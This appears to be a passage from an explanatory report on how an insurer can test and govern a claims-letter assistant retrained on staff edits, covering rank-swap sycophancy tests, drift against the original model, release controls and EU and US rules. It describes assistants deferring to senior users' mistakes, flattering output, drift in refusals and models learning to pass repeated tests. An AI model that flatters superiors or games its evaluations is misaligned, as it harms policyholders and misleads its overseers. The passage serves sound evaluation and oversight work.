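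Kaplan also recommends training a second version without the suspect part of the data, at the same size and settings, because even harmless training has side effects. Training the other model, Llama 3.1 8B, on correct medical advice alone lowered its refusal rate for harmful requests by 19 percentage points. If the insurer trained one assistant with team leaders' edits and one without, the difference would show what those edits contributed. Policyholders experience the total change, so the insurer still needs to compare the new model with the original before deciding whether to release it.

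### A test in which only the user's rank changes

To test whether the assistant defers to superiors, the insurer can give it two versions of the same mistaken request that differ only in the user's role. The claim file shows that the policy covers the leak, but the user writes that it does not and asks for the claim to be refused. The user is a trainee handler in one version and a claims director in the other. The insurer then counts how often the assistant goes along with the mistake in each version.

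The users' mistakes in the test should be about facts that don't depend on rank. A director may be entitled to approve a goodwill payment that a trainee cannot, so the assistant would be right to treat them differently. The test also needs requests in which the user is right, because otherwise an assistant that contradicted everyone would pass.

Suppose the assistant wrongly agrees with trainees 12% of the time and with directors 18% of the time. With n prompts in each group, the standard error of the gap is

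√(0.12 × 0.88 / n + 0.18 × 0.82 / n)

With 100 prompts per group, the standard error is 5.0 percentage points, so the 6-point gap is 1.2 standard errors from zero and could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 per group, the standard error is 1.6 points and the gap is 3.8 standard errors from zero, which would almost never happen by chance. About 550 prompts per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size.

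This assumes that the prompts are independent. In Kaplan's data, similarity between reworded questions multiplied the variance by up to three, and a threefold increase here would reduce the gap from 3.8 standard errors to 2.2. Matching the prompts would increase it. If 9% of the requests fool the assistant whether they come from a director or a trainee, another 9% only when they come from a director, and 3% only when they come from a trainee, an analysis of the pairs puts the same gap 5.6 standard errors from zero.

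The supplier's model may have had a gap before any retraining, so the insurer has to run the test on the original as well. If the original wrongly agreed with both ranks 12% of the time, the gap has grown by 6 points. This change is harder to measure than the gap because both models' results are noisy. With 1,000 prompts per group, and without allowing for matching, the change is 2.8 standard errors from zero.

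### Why the original model has to be the benchmark

An insurer might block any release that raises its assistant's rate of wrong agreement by more than two percentage points. Suppose the rate starts at 12% and rises by one point with each monthly release. If the insurer compares each release with the previous one, all twelve pass, and the rate reaches 24% after a year. If it compares each release with the original, it blocks the third, which is three points worse.

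Comparison with the original also needs far fewer prompts than month-to-month comparison. Reliably detecting a rise from 12% to 13% takes about 17,000 prompts per version, whereas detecting a rise from 12% to 24% takes about 160. The insurer therefore probably could not detect a single month's change, even if it had set a stricter limit.

Chance still affects the result. With 1,000 prompts per version, an unchanged assistant would appear more than two points worse about one time in twelve, and one that was actually three points worse would fall within the limit about one time in four. The insurer can repeat a borderline test with new prompts. If the test misses drift one month and the drift continues, it will be easier to detect the next month.

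Each time the insurer tests a new version, it has to put the questions to the original model again on the same server. Kaplan found that the same model's scores varied by up to about 3 points between servers, which is more than the insurer's limit. Before the supplier withdraws a base model, the insurer should test it side by side with the new one.

Some changes will be deliberate. If management has approved shorter appeals sections, the insurer can record a new target for that behaviour, with the reason and the approver's name. If the insurer instead adopted last month's assistant as the new benchmark, it would also be approving every other change in that assistant.

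### Staged release, rollback and the power to stop

A version that passes can go to a few handlers first. Two handlers who each send forty letters a day would produce 400 in a working week, enough to reveal a common fault, but a fault that affects one letter in a thousand would have a 67% chance of not appearing. The handlers' approval is also weak evidence that the model isn't sycophantic, since people liked the flattering version of GPT-4o in its trial too. Someone outside the team should read a sample of the letters, and the insurer should keep all the trial letters out of the training log until it has decided on the release.

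To go back to an earlier version of the assistant, the insurer needs that version's weights and the matching instructions, knowledge base and settings, and it should practise restoring them. If it logs which version drafted each letter, it can remove a faulty version's letters from future training and find the policyholders who received them. Some may already have given up on an appeal, and restoring the old model would not help them.

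Claims managers should not have the final say on a release if their own approvals trained it. They would be judging whether the assistant had learned their preferences correctly, and might see greater agreement with them as an improvement. US bank regulators have a useful standard for such reviews, called "effective challenge". The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) requires reviewers to have relevant expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to bring about changes. It also warns of conflicting incentives between the groups that develop and validate a model.

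At the insurer, a claims manager could have the power to stop a release, but only the compliance department could approve one. The person who approves it should not earn a bonus based on the number of letters cleared, and should set the limits before seeing the test results. If a senior executive overrules a block, the board should receive the test results and the executive's reasons. These rules are a response to the conflict of interest, and nobody appears to have tested whether they reduce drift in a retrained language model.

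### When an evaluation expires

Developers normally train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and then deploy it, so users get the same weights that the evaluators tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that if the weights change during use, the evaluation gradually stops describing the deployed model.

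The article describes a hypothetical coding assistant that learns from users' satisfaction. Some users object when it refuses a request, and many of them have legitimate reasons. The assistant learns that an objection usually means the request was fine, and over thousands of conversations it refuses less and less, even though nobody attacked it. Constantly repeating the evaluation might not solve this, because the model could learn from the tests how to pass them.

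The insurer's monthly retraining is closer to the older arrangement, because the weights stay fixed between releases and the insurer can test each version before handlers use it. The argument applies more strongly to Cursor's five-hour cycle, and fully to a model that updates after every conversation. It would also apply if the insurer tested the first version thoroughly and then relied on that result for a year.

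The initiative suggests limiting how far a model may move from its evaluated state before it is evaluated again, and keeping detailed logs of what it learned. One way to apply such a limit is to compare the model with the original. The initiative also hopes that researchers will learn to monitor the internal mechanisms behind refusals, because this might reveal damage before the model's behaviour changes.

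Kaplan's results give some support to that hope. In the model that reasoned, internal readings associated with power-seeking rose with the share of harmful advice even while its answers looked normal. But training on correct advice alone shifted these readings about twice as much as adding harmful advice then did, so an alarm based on them would also go off after harmless retraining.

### Keeping a record of what the model is rewarded for

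Tests are easier to interpret if the insurer has written down what it meant to change. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document for this purpose, called a Reward Report. It describes what the developers are optimising, why they chose it, which alternatives they rejected and how they expect it to go wrong. It also names the people the system affects and explains how they can seek redress. Model cards, which are more common, describe a trained model and its recommended uses.

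*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a report that developers update after deployment. The report specifies how often they must review the system and which events trigger an extra review, and it includes a changelog of what they changed and why. According to the paper, the changelog is the main difference from other documentation. The paper includes an example report for Meta's chatbot BlenderBot.

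The proposal was originally for reinforcement learning systems, but *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) recommends applying it to any other system that takes in data from its surroundings to pursue a goal its designers set. An assistant retrained on edited letters fits that description even if the insurer uses only supervised fine-tuning.

In March, for example, the insurer's changelog might record that it had added the marine team's letters and had considered but rejected giving every team equal weight. It might also record that the assistant now explained appeals in 455 of 500 test refusals, compared with 480 for the original model. The changelog would not prevent drift by itself, but a later reviewer could use it to see whether anyone had chosen the change. A new bonus scheme would be a sensible reason for an extra review, because it changes what handlers reward even if nobody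 alters the model.

### European rules on feedback loops

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act addresses feedback loops in high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after release. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers must eliminate or at least minimise the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any loops that remain. The article sets no numerical limit on drift.

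Article 43(4) of the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) normally requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification to a high-risk system. Changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. A provider could plan for an assistant to learn new policy wording, but could hardly rely on this exception for a loss of candour it did not foresee.

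These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for many systems, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, the National Law Review reports. Article 15 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*.

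The duties in both articles fall mainly on the provider, which can be an organisation that develops a high-risk system for its own use. An ordinary assistant for drafting and research is not high-risk, and neither is one that drafts letters about home insurance claims. The same assistant could become high-risk if the organisation used it to rank job applicants, evaluate staff or assess borrowers' creditworthiness, which are among the uses listed in Annex III. It is also unclear whether an assistant that does not change between monthly releases "continues to learn" in the sense of the Act.

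### American rules for medical devices and banks

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar rule for planned changes to medical devices. Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, added in 2022, a manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its application to market a device. FDA guidance from December 2024 recommends that a plan for AI software describe the intended changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

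The scheme is optional and covers only medical devices, which could include a hospital prediction model but not an office assistant. The insurer could use the same method by writing down in January what the year's retraining may change, such as tone and policy wording, and what it must not change, such as the explanation of appeals. Any other change would count as drift until someone outside the claims department had reviewed it.

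US banks followed SR 11-7, guidance on model risk issued in 2011, until the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced it on 17 April 2026. The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and covers credit scoring and other statistical models. It sets no enforceable standards and explicitly excludes generative AI, including drafting assistants. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, adds that the regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of such systems.

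On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued a separate framework for examiners assessing banks' use of AI, which it now calls "super intelligence". Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, stresses that the framework creates no new requirements for banks. But the framework suggests that examiners consider matters relevant to retraining, including who can approve a system at each stage, whether the bank has tested how to suspend it, and how it manages data created through feedback.

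An examination could therefore cover a bank's in-house assistant, though probably not as a priority. The OCC's framework (2026) bases risk on the possible consequences of a failure, and suggests that a simple program allowed to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model limited to internal drafting. An assistant that writes refusal letters to customers is harder to classify, especially if staff approve the letters without reading them.

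In the United States, a home insurer, unlike a bank, answers mainly to state insurance regulators. Its obligations to policyholders do not depend on how it classifies its software. If it refuses a valid claim, it is responsible whether a handler or the assistant wrote the refusal letter.
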